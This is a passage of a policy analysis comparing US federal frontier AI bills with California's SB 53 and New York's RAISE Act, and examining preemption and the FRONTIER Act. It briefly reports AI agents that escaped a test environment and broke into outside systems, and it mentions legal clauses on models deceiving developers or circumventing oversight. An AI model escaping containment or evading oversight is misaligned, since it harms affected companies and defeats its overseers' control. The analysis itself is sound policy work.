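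Some advocates now use national security to argue for federal action in general. In December, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argued that Congress, rather than the states, should control a technology so central to security and foreign relations. This argument supports federal rules but leaves open how strict they should be. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

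### How far the bills got

A count of bills shows a clear difference between binding developers and instructing agencies. It covers December 2024 to early December 2026.

| | Would bind developers | Would only direct agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 | 4 |
| Left committee on their own | 0 | 3 |
| Passed a chamber on their own | 0 | 0 |
| Became law inside a larger bill | 0 | 1 |

The seven binding bills are the four in the earlier table, Kennedy's, Schiff's and the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which would set disclosure requirements. The agency bills are Obernolte's on CAISI, the two on voluntary NIST programs, and the proposal for an NSA security playbook. The House and Senate versions of the playbook proposal count as one bill, as do the two versions of the FRONTIER Act. Congress enacted a narrower version of the playbook proposal in the 2025 defense act.

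If a bill's type didn't affect whether it left committee, the three bills that did would all be among the four agency bills only about 2 percent of the time (4 of 165 possible combinations). But that calculation treats the three as separate successes, and they are closer to one because the same committee approved them on the same day. Also, most bills on any subject die in committee, and Schiff's had only just been introduced.

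The result also depends on which bills the count includes. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of AI bills in Congress, many unrelated to frontier safety. The count here excludes unintroduced drafts and bills limited to DNA orders, military suppliers or exports. It also excludes Warner's bill and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Including those two would increase the number of proposals but not the number passed.

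Including export bills would make a bigger difference, because the House passed one, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. The House was therefore willing to burden companies' foreign business to keep technology from rivals. The general safety bills would also restrict what developers do at home, and none of them reached a House vote.

### Whether incidents did more than the security argument

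The agent incidents of 2026 gave lawmakers new reasons to act. Subramanyam, the sponsor of one bill, asked for containment language in its text because of the Hugging Face attack. Hawley and Blumenthal had already named loss of control as a risk in 2025, but a year later they could cite real cases instead of predictions.

The timing of the bills can make the OpenAI incident seem more influential than it was. Houchin cited the incident when she introduced the FRONTIER Act, but its sponsors had released a draft with the same basic approach seven weeks earlier. The kill-switch bill also came days after the incident, and its sponsors may well have started writing it before. The approaching election and warnings from people inside the companies also gave members reasons to introduce bills.

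The incidents are also hard to separate from the security argument. An AI agent that breaks into a government website is a cybersecurity problem as well as a control problem, and Hawley and Blumenthal warned in their letter about "our cyber infrastructure." A security argument based on such an event doesn't depend on the belief that America is in a race with China.

Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after a crisis, citing laws passed after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. One of them is the $280 billion semiconductor and research law of 2022. Competition with China was a major argument for that law, but the law offered chip companies subsidies, which are much easier to pass than safety duties that companies may resist.

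The incidents probably did more than talk of dominance to bring frontier safety bills back into discussion in 2026, but they did not lead to a vote on a binding bill before the election. Houchin argued in July that guardrails would help America stay ahead of its adversaries. Less than eight weeks later, the Republican speaker said that companies could regulate themselves, and the House recessed for the campaign.

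## State laws passed without the China argument, and efforts to override them

While frontier AI bills stalled in Congress, three states passed their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois had enacted a third law by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared all three. Supporters of the California and New York laws mainly cited public safety and openness, so the two laws provide a rough comparison group for federal measures justified on national security grounds.

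### What developers have to do

Both laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Most duties fall on large developers, those with over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it addresses that danger, and how it protects unreleased model weights. When the company releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

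Both laws count loss of control as a catastrophic risk. They also cover the period before release, which federal measures have mostly not covered. A company's framework must address risks from its own use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms." Every three months, the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of those risks.

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act. The figure for California's maximum penalty comes from the bill tracker BillTrack50.

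| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same |
| Legal instrument | State statute | State statute |
| Risks | Misuse and loss of control, including from internal use; theft of weights | The same |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who can check compliance? | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
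| How easily undone? | The legislature can repeal it, or Congress can override it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

New York also makes large developers register, name their main owners and pay the new office's costs. The department has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

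New York can't enforce its law until January 2027. California's attorney general could have brought a case at any time in 2026, but no case appears to have become public by early December. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that reflects good compliance or little checking, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Both laws let a company choose its own risk thresholds instead of setting a safety level its models must reach. The company pays a penalty if it breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

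*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose information that lawmakers can use later. Singer and colleagues still want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

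In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason may be the law's wording, under which a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it falls under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

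The same condition applies to stolen weights, so if Chinese spies copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California unless someone got hurt. A bill written by people worried about China would probably require companies to report such a theft even if no one was hurt.

### How supporters justified the laws

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it into a transparency law using the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, adopted the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Ronald Reagan had made that phrase famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

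SB 53 opens with 16 findings, none of which mentions China or any other foreign rival. The findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, and say the public needs consistent information from developers. New York's findings give much the same reasons.

California's AI safety law does mention competitiveness. Its first finding is that the state "is leading the world" in AI, and another is that transparency can advance competition. The law also provides for a public computing cluster for researchers, if the legislature funds it. When he signed the bill, Governor Newsom said California could protect communities while making sure that the AI industry "continues to thrive," according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

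So California's leaders also felt they had to reassure people about the industry's future, and they differed from Congress only in degree. They presented the law as compatible with leadership in AI, but not as a way to beat a rival.

### Dilution without the China argument

Both laws are weaker than the bills that came before them. In 2024 the California legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it. Opponents had warned that the bill would help China, but Newsom raised a different objection in the part of his veto message quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted a law based on better evidence of what AI systems could do.

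SB 53 left out SB 1047's toughest requirements, and lawmakers removed more during the session. They gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects as whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

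New York's bill changed even more after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to changes. The amendments, which became law on March 27, 2026, removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, bringing New York's law close to California's.

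By the six questions, these bills were clearly diluted, even though nobody had recast them as security measures. Industry lobbying and cautious executives weaken safety bills however they are presented, so critics of security framing can't blame it for every loss in a federal bill.

After amendment, both states' laws still covered loss of control and internal use, the subjects that critics expect security framing to exclude. CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks", by contrast, left out loss of control.

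### How far the comparison goes

These laws show that American legislators can impose enforceable duties on frontier developers without arguing that they will help beat China. SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk.

The state laws don't show that safety rules would pass Congress without the China argument. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. Bills there don't need 60 percent of the upper chamber, and state senators aren't responsible for the balance of power with China. California also has unusual leverage because several leading developers are based there and can't easily ignore its laws.

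The laws' modest demands were just as important to their passage. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A law that mostly requires companies to continue what they are doing is much easier to pass than one that lets officials stop a release. California's Democratic governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024.

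A fairer federal comparison would be a bill that contained only SB 53's duties and was promoted only on safety grounds, but Congress has never voted on one.

Though modest, SB 53 can influence stronger laws. Singer and colleagues note that it inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53, and the Institute for Law & AI found that the transparency rules in the bill's June draft resembled those in California and New York. Even if SB 53 never leads to a fine, it has given Congress tested language that includes loss of control.

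### The campaign to override state laws

The main argument for removing these laws has been the need to compete with China. After the House passed its ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly supported a five-year compromise, then turned against it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

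That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once it was clear it would fail. Many objections also had little to do with frontier models. Republican governors were defending their states' powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians.

In November 2025 House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Trump encouraged them, posting that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." The leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected. The final act included the rules on protecting model weights at Pentagon contractors but did not override state laws.

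Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 in which he wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that excessive state regulation stood in the way of winning. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to challenge laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

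In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again called for preempting state laws on AI development. It cited national security and foreign policy among its reasons, using the security argument to support removing safety duties.

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of the three state laws. The race argument has been much more effective at stopping new federal rules than at removing existing state ones, probably in good part because Senate procedure lets a small group of senators block most bills, including one that would override SB 53. The argument may therefore persuade fewer legislators than its record against federal safety bills suggests.

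### Trading SB 53 for the FRONTIER Act

Some supporters of federal rules would accept preemption in return for stronger duties. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress could have extended the ban, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

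In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose ban is narrower but has no expiry date. It covers state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the ban's targets.

For a large developer in California, the July bill would change the following duties.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
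|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company decides how strict it is | It has to meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Loss of control or theft of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Internal use | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the Commerce Department every three months |
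| Stopping a dangerous model | No power | Emergency orders |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | No new protection |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned generally, with a good-faith exception | Banned in reports on new models, if made knowingly |

Once fully in force, the federal duties would be stronger in most respects. A company with $500 million in annual revenue could treat a single $1 million fine as a minor expense, since it equals 0.2 percent of that revenue. But thirty days of the same violation could cost the company $30 million under the federal bill. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties if they opted in.

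The July bill's weak point would be the transition from state to federal rules. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, but the federal requirement would not begin until March 1, 2028. Commerce would have until August 28, 2027, to set up a system for incident reports. The largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one that could take them on.

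Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in July that the market for verifiers "will take years to set up." Federal deadlines also slip. The White House's DNA screening policy came out 15 months late.

The gap would be partial. Emergency orders and reports on new models would not have to wait for new regulations, and a developer might well leave its framework online. But if the developer broke a promise in that framework in the summer of 2027, California could not fine it under SB 53, and the federal framework rule would not yet apply.

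Some of SB 53 might survive preemption. The July bill would preempt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and lawyers could argue over whether "new" covers a law already in force. California's whistleblower protections might also remain in effect, since they limit retaliation against employees, which the bill's list of preempted subjects doesn't mention. But employees would have less to report if the state could no longer enforce the rest of the law.

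California would also lose the ability to go further. Its legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need additional legislation. A new bill, the Assure Act, would cover more companies and place outside safety auditors in the major ones (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt the auditing requirement even if a later administration licensed hardly any federal verifiers.

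Congress could close most of the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins. A milder measure than preemption can also address companies' complaint about duplicate paperwork. Under the RAISE Act, New York can let a developer meet its incident reporting duty by following an equally strict federal standard and sending the state a copy.

Trahan's December revision of the bill, which leaves room for stronger state laws, would let California keep adding requirements.
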